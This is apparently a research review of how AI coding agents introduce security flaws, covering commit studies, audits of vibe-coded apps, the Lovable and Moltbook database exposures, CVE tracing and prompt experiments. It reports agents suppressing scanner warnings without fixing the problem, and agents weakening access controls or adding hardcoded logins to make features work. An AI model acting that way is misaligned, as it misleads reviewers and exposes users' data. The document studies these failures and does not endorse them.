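Two further studies compare agents' code with human code, with opposite results. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed commits by agents and people from May 2025 to May 2026 in 182 projects that had used agents for at least three months. Per line, the agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings as the human commits, and 1.51 times as many high-severity findings.

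This is close to SWE-chat's result for collaborative commits, which had about 1.2 times as many findings per line as human-only ones. Both gaps are much smaller than the one for vibe coding, possibly because the agents in both cases worked alongside people who knew the project and changed some of the code. Unmarked agent commits in Xia and Miller's human group probably also make their gap look smaller than it is.

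*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found at least one risky pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of pattern. The study used the same AIDev pull requests as the research on dependencies, and 4,027 by people, all opened before August 2025.

Most of that difference came from two patterns. Agents less often wrote credentials into the code (0.9% compared with 2.2%), and less often used commands that run a piece of text as code (0.2% compared with 0.8%). The agents also differed greatly from one another:

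| Author | Pull requests with a risky pattern | Median size in changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 1.6% | 96 |
| Codex | 2.5% | 63 |
| People | 4.6% | 52 |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 495 |

Claude Code's rate is high largely because its pull requests were nearly ten times as long as the human ones. Per line, Kraishan found only negligible differences between any of the agents and people. Claude Code's rate also comes from just 241 pull requests, about 23 of which contained a risky pattern.

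The human pull requests are an imperfect comparison group. Kraishan chose them only from projects that agents had also worked on, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The rest may have involved different kinds of software. Simple pattern matching is also easy to get wrong. An early version of one pattern flagged ordinary import lines as unsafe file paths, which inflated that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

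Both studies could be right about their own samples. Codex opened most of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's data, which end before the large growth in agent use. Xia and Miller cover ten more months and use a far broader set of rules. Neither team could assign the same tasks to agents and people, so a difference of 14% in one direction or a few percentage points in the other could easily come from differences in the tasks.

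General measures of code quality give mixed results. Khosravani and Mockus report that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to introduce bugs. But Xia and Miller found that developers corrected agents' code at a 46% higher rate than human code. These measures all depend on somebody noticing a problem, which is less likely with a vulnerability than with an ordinary bug.

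### Private code

All of these studies use public projects, but many professional developers work on private company code, where vulnerability rates could be higher or lower. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may struggle more with old, undocumented company code but do better with well-organized internal libraries. Companies may also require reviews and security scans that a hobby project lacks.

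Security companies that scan their customers' private code, such as Apiiro, are in a good position to measure how often agents write vulnerable code. But they also sell tools for fixing vulnerabilities, so they benefit from alarming results. A rising total of findings would not by itself show that agents write less secure code, because customers who adopt agents also produce more code. A useful report would give the number of lines or commits scanned, a comparison with human code from the same companies, and the share of findings that were real vulnerabilities.

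### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The field studies agree that most commits, pull requests and files contain no security finding, and that the findings often involve unchecked outside input used in a file path, a command or a database query. Both teams that counted introduced and fixed findings across all kinds of work found more introduced than fixed. The headline figures range from 1.5% to 12.1%, but reading them as a ranking would be a mistake.

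| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files labelled as AI-written that contain a weakness | 12.1% |
| Kraishan | Agents' pull requests with a risky pattern in the added lines | 2.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Marked commits that introduce a security finding | 1.7% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Uncommented pull requests that change the total number of findings | 1.5% |
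| Baumann and colleagues | New findings per 1,000 vibe-coded lines | 0.47 |

The choice of unit alone can change the result by more than the whole range in this table. In Liu and colleagues' data, the rate is 1.7% of commits but 26% of projects. A file built up over many commits has had more chances to pick up a flaw than any single commit, so the fall from 12.1% to 1.7% does not show that AI tools became seven times safer between 2024 and 2026.

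The studies also differ in what they scan for and which findings they count. The GitHub Actions rule that produced a third of the findings in SWE-chat could hardly contribute to Liu and colleagues' count, because they excluded configuration files. Kraishan's eight patterns cover much less than Semgrep's rules. Liu and colleagues require a new finding to be on a changed line, while Baumann and colleagues, who also use Semgrep, do not.

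Comparisons within a study are safer because each study applies the same rules to both sides. Baumann and colleagues' fourfold difference between vibe-coded and human-only commits is more informative than their figure of 0.47, which would change if they switched off a single rule. Theirs is also the only one of these comparisons that isolates code written almost entirely by agents, so it needs repeating on a different group of developers.

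## Missing and weakened access control in deployed applications

Most of the studies of real commits relied on static analysis, which rarely detects a missing access check, so their low rates leave out much of this problem. When researchers audited live vibe-coded applications, broken access control was the most common type of flaw.

### Where an access check belongs

A web application runs partly in the visitor's browser and partly on a server that holds the data. Checks in the browser don't protect that data, because visitors control their own browsers. If a clinic's booking site only hides the "all appointments" button from patients, a patient can still send the request the button sends. The server has to check, for every request, whether the user is allowed to take that action on that record, which is called server-side authorization.

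Many vibe-coded applications have little server code of their own. Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from a description, often connects them to Supabase, a hosted database service that accepts queries directly from the browser. The browser identifies the application with a key that is public by design, so the protection depends on row-level security, a set of database rules on who may read or change which rows. For the booking site, the rule for reading appointments could look like this:

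```sql
CREATE POLICY read_own ON appointments
  FOR SELECT USING (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

The database checks the condition in the last brackets for every row. Since `auth.uid()` is the logged-in user's ID, patients receive only their own appointments, even if they request the whole table.

| Setting for the table | What a patient who requests every appointment receives |
|---|---|
| Row-level security on, with the rule above | Their own appointments |
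| Row-level security on, with no rule | Nothing |
| Row-level security on, with the condition "true" | Everyone's appointments |
| Row-level security off | Everyone's appointments |

### Missing, loosened and wrong checks

A patient who receives no data sees an empty page. This looks like a bug, so the site's owner may ask the agent to fix it. The right fix is to add the rule above, but the appointments also appear if the agent sets the condition to "true" or turns off row-level security. An owner who tests the site with only one account will not notice the difference.

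An agent can overlook an access rule that the application needs, or loosen one that already exists. An attacker can exploit both mistakes equally well, but a reviewer is more likely to catch a loosened rule because it appears in the project's history as a changed line, while a rule that was never written doesn't appear there at all.

An access check can also be present but wrong. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app on Lovable whose login check was reversed, so it gave full access to visitors who had not logged in and blocked those who had. The app exposed 18,697 user records.

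### Why scanners miss an absent check

A scanner can search for SQL injection because the flaw follows the same pattern in every application, but a missing access check has no such pattern. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a web address that returns an invoice by its number. Whether that code is flawed depends on the application's purpose. It is correct if the company treats invoices as shared documents, but flawed if each invoice belongs to one customer.

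The access check may also be in another place, such as a function that runs before every request. A scanner that flagged all code that fetches a record by number would produce mostly false alarms. A scanner that looked for a familiar login check would find one and pass the code.

Duarte and colleagues tested how well automated tools find missing or weakened access control, using 30 flaws that the developers of 25 open-source applications had published since 2025. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. An AI agent with no particular instructions found three. The same model found 19 when the researchers' system made it list every address the application responds to, work out who should have access to each, and look for a request that would break that rule. A second model confirmed only about half of the system's reports, so a person still has to check them.

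Language models can also mistake useless code for a real check. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a business application that checks whether a user may delete an access token. The check uses that user's own identity instead of looking up the token's owner, so it always passes, and any user can delete someone else's token if they know its ID. When the researchers showed a language model this code and asked for access flaws, it reported none.

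### An audit of 200 live applications

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 study of finished applications. The researchers searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in projects and found 9,041 open-source applications, 96% of them for the web. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and went from first to last commit in about eight days. They found working links to live versions of 1,007 applications and audited 200 live ones.

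Two AI auditors, one of them Claude Code, searched the code for flaws. Two of the researchers then checked each report against the code and the live site, and counted a flaw only if both thought an attacker could exploit it. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median affected application had six. The researchers rated 65.8% of the flaws as high or critical severity.

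Broken access control affected 64% of the applications, more than injection (54%) or faulty login and identity checks (51.5%). It accounted for 339 of the flaws, 77% of them in server code, where access should be checked. These flaws were more serious than average, with 79% rated high or critical.

### How the flaws got in

Two researchers also examined the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw and sorted the causes into eight "failure modes".

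| Failure mode | What happened | Share of flaws | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the user did not ask for | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes an insecure shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent protected one part of the code but not others that needed the same protection | 9.3% | 66% |
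| Function-fix side effects | The agent weakened a control to get something working | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a necessary step to the user, who did not take it | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent postponed a security task and never returned to it | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist, such as an invented encryption function | 1.1% | 62% |
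| Insecure instructions | The instructions asked for something insecure | 0.8% | 100% |

Hidden security rules are requirements that an experienced developer would meet without being told, such as checking on the server who owns a record. Omitting them rarely changes anything the user can see. In a demo-oriented design, the security shortcut is deliberate. One application went live with users' access tokens stored in the browser in an encoding that anyone can reverse, even though a comment described this as suitable for a demonstration.

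In a typical case of a fix weakening a control, an agent responded to an error from the login service by adding a second way to log in with a hardcoded username and password. This let users log in despite the error, but it also let in anyone who read the code.

The following example of incomplete change propagation is a simplified version of code from one of the audited applications:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', checkApiKey, newRoutes)  // requires a key
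app.post('/extract-frames', extractFrames)  // open to anyone
app.post('/transcribe', transcribeAudio)    // open to anyone
```

The agent wrote a working key check for a new group of functions but did not add it to 11 older functions. A scanner that only looks for a key check somewhere in the application would miss this omission.

Flaws from missing protections outnumbered those from weakened controls by more than six to one (658 to 100). The real ratio may be lower, because if an agent loosened a rule before the first commit, the history doesn't show the original rule and the flaw looks like a missing protection. The counts also come from all 1,186 flaws, and the ratio for access control alone could be different, since most of the fixes that weakened something affected access control.

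Calling these flaws the agent's mistakes is also debatable, because in most cases the user had not asked for the missing protection, though vibe coding is aimed at people who would not know to ask. When the researchers replayed 70 of the original tasks, agents reintroduced the flaw in about a quarter of the runs, so some of the flaws were not one-off accidents.

### What the 91% can support

The study has no matched set of applications built by people, so it cannot show that agents write less secure applications than people do. The researchers list industry figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security risks, which put broken access control at 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing this with the 64% for vibe-coded applications, which is about 17 times as high, because the two datasets cover different software and come from different methods of finding flaws.

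Popular open-source applications have access control flaws too. Yang and colleagues found 112 exploitable ones in projects including Grafana and Gitea by combining a language model with automatic proof. These projects are much larger than a typical vibe-coded application, so the count doesn't give a comparable rate, but it suggests that a similar search of human-written applications would find many flaws.

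The number of flaws per 1,000 lines, 0.41 in this audit, would show a difference between agent-written and human-written applications much more clearly than the share of applications with at least one flaw. The audited applications had an average of about six flaws each, though some had far more than others. If people wrote applications of the same size with half as many flaws, spread just as unevenly, about 80% of those applications would still contain at least one, by a rough calculation.

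AI auditors found the flaws, and one of them, Claude Code, had written many of the applications, which could have biased the results. The researchers say that two people confirmed every flaw and that the second auditor reduced any bias. They also asked two outside security researchers to review 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and these reviewers found nothing the auditors had missed. The auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application.

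These are good reasons to believe that the flaws are real and that the auditors missed few. However, they do not make up for the lack of a human comparison group, and the people who confirmed the flaws knew that the applications were vibe-coded.

The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only open-source applications and two tools. The results for the Claude Code and Lovable groups were similar, so the pattern does not depend on just one of the tools. But a company's internal application might go through more review than a public project built in a week. The 91% is strong evidence that live applications of the kind in this sample usually contain an exploitable flaw, but it does not measure how much of that is due to AI.

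### The Lovable case

The best-known case of missing row-level security began on 20 March 2025. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes examining Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one of the site's database queries returned the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses.

Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to test 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each homepage, recorded the page's requests to outside services, and changed each request to ask for all the data. They found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

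The script never logged in or looked beyond the homepage, so it missed any table that only other pages use. But Palmer does not say whether anyone checked which tables were meant to be public. Palmer and the colleague also worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. That is a reason to read their criticism of Lovable with care, although others could repeat the test.

Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a row-level security rule, not whether the rule was right, so a rule with the condition "true" would pass. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, the database now appeared to enforce its rules for logged-in users, but removing the login information from a request bypassed them. Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

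The flaw became CVE-2025-48757 on 29 May 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it as an insufficient row-level security policy that lets outsiders read or write the databases of generated sites. The entry is marked "disputed" because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and still listed the dispute in April 2026.

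Many Lovable customers chose the platform because they cannot program, and they are unlikely to know that their database needs row-level security, the rules that control who can access each row. Lovable is right that customers decide what to publish, and only they know which data should be private, but a platform can at least make tables private by default. Pluto Security notes in *CVE-2025–48757* that Lovable and similar platforms have improved their defaults, but that wrong or incomplete row-level security is still the most common flaw its scans find in such projects. Developers often misapply the rules or override them.

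### Scans of other live sites

Security companies have since scanned larger numbers of vibe-coded sites. Escape's *Methodology* reports that a scan of 5,600 live applications found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records. Escape looked for missing access checks by repeating requests without login information, and reviewed a sample of the results by hand. It calls its figures lower bounds because it avoided tests that could damage a site, such as injection attacks.

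More than 4,000 of the applications were built with Lovable. Escape took many of these from the same showcase that Palmer had used, so the two results are not independent. Escape also warns that showcases and online forums over-represent applications that somebody is promoting.

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (June 2026) reported on live sites that use Supabase. The 98% includes sites with findings of any severity, and about half of the 6,185 findings were rated low or informational. Only 173 sites (16%) had a critical finding.

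| Source | What the researchers examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer | Homepages of 1,645 Lovable projects | A database address with inadequate protection | 10.3% of projects |
| Escape | 5,600 live applications, without harmful tests | A vulnerability found by scanning from outside | About 0.4 per application |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 live sites that use Supabase | Any finding, including informational ones | 98% of sites |
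| The 2026 audit | Code and live versions of 200 applications | A flaw that two researchers judged exploitable | 91% of applications, about 6 flaws each |

The audit found about 16 times as many flaws per application as Escape did. Much of that gap is probably because the audit included reading the code, while a scan from outside misses most of what an application does. The security companies sell protection against the flaws they report, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, although Escape's cautious method makes this less of a concern.

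Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit and similar tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The rest may include many websites that are supposed to be public, so the total can't be used as a count of security flaws.

### Over-broad permissions in the cloud

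Programs, like people, need permissions. If the booking site runs on a cloud service such as Amazon's AWS, a permission policy determines which files it can read and which databases it can change. An attacker who takes over the site can do everything the policy allows. Developers often set these permissions in configuration files, which tools such as Terraform use to create the servers, storage and policies.

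An over-broad policy is easy to overlook because the access the user asked for still works. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A model might allow access to everything whose name starts with "project-", when the user meant only the contents of a folder called "project-data". Developers could then also read files under "project-salaries".

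*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure configuration files between January 2025 and May 2026. Language models labelled most of the changes, and the researchers used a hand-checked sample to correct the resulting estimates. They estimate that 9.8% of people's pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% of those openly made by agents and 14.2% of those in which only the commits showed an agent's involvement. The difference between 14.2% and 9.8% could be due to chance or labelling errors.

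Agents' pull requests were also about four times as long as people's, which gives them more opportunities to change a permission. Broadening permissions is often correct, because a new feature may need access to new data. Among agents' pull requests that added something to an existing set-up, 24.1% broadened permissions, but the study does not measure how many of these permissions were unnecessary.

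Unnecessary permissions are common whoever writes the policy. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared what 789 AWS applications were allowed to do with what their code did, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications, which had 419 permissions on average and needed fewer than two. A single asterisk in a policy can grant hundreds of permissions. The study did not separate applications written with AI help from the rest, so 47.7% is a rough baseline for agents and people together.

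In a controlled test, *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compared configuration files written by models with files written by people. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 wrote files for 100 tasks, and Shaw ran the same three scanners on those files and on 634 human-written ones. Among files of similar size, the models' files had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource (such as a server or a storage folder) as the human-written files.

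That ratio is probably too high. In 52 of the tasks, the prompt asked for something insecure, such as an open port, though the models still did worse than people when Shaw left these tasks out. The program that counted resources also missed many in two of the four file formats, which inflates the models' rate. Only about 7% of the findings clearly concerned identity and permissions. The choice of scanner also affects the results. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026), Claude Opus 4's pass rate was 92.5% with one scanner and 23.1% with another.

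When a scanner flags a permission, an agent may remove the warning without fixing the problem. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on repairing configuration files that a scanner had flagged. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the warning in 83.3% of cases. The researchers could compare the planned set-up before and after 14 of its repairs to real projects, and the original problem remained in ten. Across the study, nine of the misleading repairs, which removed the warning but not the problem, involved a rule that covered every resource. All nine left that rule in place.

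Newer models may make stored files public less often. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) found no setting that did so in 16 pieces of software written by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. But its first search, which covered only four kinds of insecure code, found nothing, and a search for more kinds found several defects in the same files.

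## Flaws that became recorded vulnerabilities or incidents

Public vulnerability databases record flaws in real software that someone considered serious enough to report. Many records link to the fix, so researchers can use them to look for flaws that came from an AI tool.

### How a flaw gets a public record

Before a flaw becomes a recorded vulnerability, somebody has to notice it and report it, usually to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers can then request a CVE number and publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the affected versions. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) describes two main routes into GitHub's advisory database. Maintainers now publish most advisories first in their own GitHub projects. GitHub imports others from the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitHub reviews some of these advisories and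 matches them to the packages they affect, so that it can warn projects that use those packages.

A CVE number does not prove that the flaw exists. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's database.

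### Tracing a flaw to an agent

Researchers work backwards from the repair. For the Data Formulator flaw, where Copilot's code pasted a table name into a database query, they would take these steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the flaw, usually through a link in the advisory.
2. See which old lines the fix changed or deleted, in this case the line with the query.
3. Use "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the old line came from.
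4. Check that earlier commit for an attribution marker.

The third step often goes wrong. The last commit to change a line may only have reformatted it. A fix that adds a missing access check may not change any old lines, which leaves nothing to trace. A family of methods called SZZ, after its inventors' initials, automates the search. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes a version in which language models first work out the cause of the flaw and then follow the relevant lines back through the project's history. Its F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, was up to 65% higher than that of the best earlier method. Where the gain was 65%, the earlier method can't have scored above about 0.61.

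The fourth step fails if the marker is gone. Maintainers often combine the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which may remove the co-author lines. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) instead uses a classifier that recognizes AI-written code by its style, applied to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Almost identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects, probably because developers had used the same models. This method can find unmarked AI code, but it can also mislabel human-written code as AI-written.

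### Vibe Security Radar

The best-known count of flaws introduced by AI tools is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which covers advisories published since May 2025. The lab collects advisories from several databases and uses git blame to trace the available fixes back to earlier commits. It then searches those commits for signs of about 40 AI tools. According to Vibe Security Radar's method page, a language model then assesses from each fix whether the commit with signs of AI use introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

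In the project's code repository, Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of this first screening at about 80%, so roughly one in five cases that pass it is wrong. A second model with access to the affected project's history then investigates those cases, which should remove some of the errors. It decides whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw, which is a looser standard than whether that code introduced it.

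| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2025 | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026, up to the 20th | 35 |

The 2025 figure comes from Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, and the monthly figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The total had risen from 74 to 78 by 24 March, the last date the dashboard covers. The lab rated 43 of the 78 as high or critical severity.

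Several of the recent cases involve access control. In a program called MyTube, visitors who had not logged in could register a passkey and become administrators. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, matched senders to its approved list by display name, which senders can change.

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and Aether one each. These counts don't rank the tools by safety, because Claude Code signs its commits by default, whereas Copilot's suggestions inside a code editor leave no trace.

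### The estimate of five to ten times as many

Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number was probably five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. Zhao's main example was OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. Its developers had removed most traces of AI tools, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

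One unusual project is a weak basis for an estimate about all open-source software. If AI tools caused all 300 OpenClaw flaws, counting them would raise the total from 74 to about 354, nearly five times as many, even if the lab missed nothing in other projects. Other projects may keep more of their markers, and people may have introduced some of OpenClaw's flaws.

A large undercount is also likely because the lab had a fix to trace for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. If AI tools caused flaws equally often in the rest, the total would be about four times as high, even without allowing for missing markers. This makes the estimate plausible, but nobody has measured the true number.

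Zhao also told The Register that the low count is not evidence that AI code is safe. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits by March 2026, so if AI tools had caused only 74 of about 50,000 flaws, their code would be far safer than human code. Zhao considers this implausible and attributes the low count to gaps in detection.

The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison uses mismatched figures. Many flaws reported in early 2026 were in older code, and GitGuardian found Claude Code's marker on only 0.4% of public commits in 2025. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories the lab could trace, which is higher than that 0.4%, so AI tools do not look unusually safe.

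### Agents that repair flaws

In a study submitted for publication in October 2026, Segal and colleagues reported a larger number, which is easy to misread. They searched the commits cited in all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September and found signs of coding agents in 469 advisories. A cited commit credited an AI tool directly in 448 of these and only added instructions or settings for an agent in the other 21. They had already excluded 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a human contributor, not the coding agent of that name.

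An advisory usually cites the commit that repaired the flaw, so an agent marker on that commit suggests that an agent helped with the repair. A person may have written the flawed code years before, so the 469 advisories are not a count of flaws that agents caused. Segal and colleagues say that they did not measure the security of agent-written code. They also did not determine the role of each cited commit, and some may be tests or releases instead of repairs.

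The share of advisories with visible traces of agents in the fix rose quickly, from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and to between 6.4% and 9.9% in the months from July to September. The flaws were about as severe as those in other advisories from the same months, but 11.1% involved requests to forbidden addresses, compared with 5.4% of the others. This difference may just reflect which projects adopted agents early. Agents did badly on this type of flaw in Wu and colleagues' test, but here they were apparently helping to fix it.

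### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. On 21 August 2025, its maintainers accepted a pull request that added an automatic check of pull request titles. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack* notes that the pull request carried the line "Generated with Claude Code". The new check included this command:

```yaml
echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
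```

GitHub inserts the pull request's title into the command before running it, so anyone could open a pull request with their own command in the title, and the project's system would run that command. The check also used a setting that gave it the project's permissions even when an outsider opened the pull request.

People made mistakes too. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, Strumpflohner (2025) explains that the project required human approval for every pull request but still used an old default that gave automated jobs write access. When the maintainers learned of the danger, they removed the vulnerable check from the main branch, but the attacker used an older branch that still contained it.

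The attacker stole the token for publishing Nx packages and released malicious versions, which stayed online for about four hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the malware leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

CVE-2025-10894 is unusually easy to trace to the agent. GitLab's entry for it links to the pull request, and the official advisory, as reproduced by OSV, identifies the workflow that the pull request added as the root cause. The marker is good evidence that Claude Code was involved, although Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) says only that Claude Code is "estimated" to have generated the code. The flawed check allowed the attack, but the old permission setting made it much more damaging.

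### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code from his idea of the technical architecture. In early 2026, the security company Wiz browsed the site like an ordinary visitor and within minutes found the key to its Supabase database in the page's code. Anyone with this key could read and change every table, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

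The key is meant to be public, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that Moltbook had no row-level security to limit which data the key could access. The agent built a working site without this protection, and Schlicht put it online.

Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* reports that the database held about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million tokens that could be used to impersonate agents, more than 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI keys. Outsiders could access these records, but the figures don't show whether anyone stole them. Wiz told Moltbook about the problem before disclosing it publicly, and CPO Magazine reports that the site was secure within hours. After a first fix, however, Wiz could still edit existing posts.

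### Why the counts are not rates

Small applications rarely get a CVE. The CVE system mainly serves software that other people install or build on, because those people need to know which version to update. The operator of a single website can fix it for every visitor at once. One CVE can also cover many applications, as CVE-2025-48757 does for sites built with Lovable. A near miss such as react-codeshift may never get a CVE.

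The increase from six recorded cases in January 2026 to 35 in March does not show that agents became more error-prone. The amount of AI-written code is growing fast and flaws often take years to discover, so the number of recorded flaws would rise steeply even if agents made the same number of mistakes per commit, or somewhat fewer.

AI tools also help people find more flaws, including old ones in human-written code. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in July 2026, about five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs for the year, after numbers ran more than 46% above the original prediction. But according to The Next Web, the security company VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first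 half of 2026 and found that exploitation had not risen with discovery.

The large number of reports also delays the records. Segal and colleagues found that the median wait for GitHub to review an advisory published by a maintainer rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. A count of reviewed advisories that runs up to the present will therefore miss many recent cases.

The number of AI-written commits at risk is unknown too. The Register reports more than 15 million Claude Code commits on GitHub by March. Dividing all 74 cases by that number gives about five per million commits, whereas Liu and colleagues found new security issues in 1.7% of marked commits, or 17,000 per million. Many of those issues are not exploitable, but most of the 15 million commits are probably in projects whose flaws nobody would look for or publish, so dividing by all of them makes the risk look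 far too small.

A better denominator would be the AI-written commits in a fixed set of projects that regularly publish advisories, each followed for the same length of time. Suppose researchers chose 500 widely used packages and followed every commit from the first half of 2026 for two years:

| | Agents' commits | People's commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits followed | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Commits that introduced a recorded flaw | 40 | 120 |
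| Rate per 10,000 commits | 2.0 | 1.5 |

People introduced three times as many recorded flaws in this example, but agents had the higher rate. Because both groups worked on the same projects in the same period, a new bug-hunting tool would affect both counts. The researchers would still need to account for agents' longer commits, for instance by also counting lines, and for differences in the kinds of code each group wrote.

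Researchers would also have to identify the agents' commits. Khosravani and Mockus searched 180 million repositories for traces of agents, but even a search that large misses tools that leave no marker in commits. For a smaller set of projects, researchers could ask the developers to log their sessions, as in the SWE-chat dataset, and record whether an agent or a person wrote each line before anyone knows which lines contain a flaw.

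## How the model, the prompt and the surrounding code change the rate

Researchers test whether another model or a better prompt would prevent a flaw by giving agents the same task several times and changing one condition at a time. They run these experiments because a public record of a flaw cannot show whether either change would have prevented it.

### Replaying 70 real flaws

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, did this with flaws from their audit of 200 live applications. They drew 70 at random from the flaws whose history they could reconstruct, with several from every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each flaw they took these steps:

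1. They restored the project to its state before the flaw. If the commit that introduced it had also added a lot of other code, they removed only the change that caused the flaw.
2. They wrote a request for the same feature that did not mention the security problem.
3. They had an agent carry out the request.
4. They checked by hand whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had come back.

They did this with eight configurations and three repeats of each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing from the baseline.

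| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Harness with an added security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 50 | 23.8% |
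| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code worked about as well as the security skill, with a difference of only two runs. The stronger model did no better than the baseline, and the weaker one did clearly worse.

The best measures mainly helped when agents left out protections that the user had not asked for. The production request cut how often these flaws came back from 24% to 6%. When agents had to fix an error, they still weakened a security control in 26% of runs with either measure, down from 48%. The security skill made no difference to security tasks that the agent had postponed and forgotten.

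The detailed technical prompt nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agents followed such instructions more literally and so used less of their own judgment about security. The instructions may also have led the agents to an insecure design, for example by specifying where to store login tokens. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not compare detailed prompts with and without such design choices.

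In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration (22%), the three identical repeats did not all have the same result. That figure understates how unpredictable the agents were, because in most combinations the flaw never returned. The published totals imply that it returned at least once in 186 to 226 combinations. In more than half of those, the same agent with the same prompt also avoided the flaw at least once, so a single safe result is weak evidence that an agent will avoid the flaw next time.

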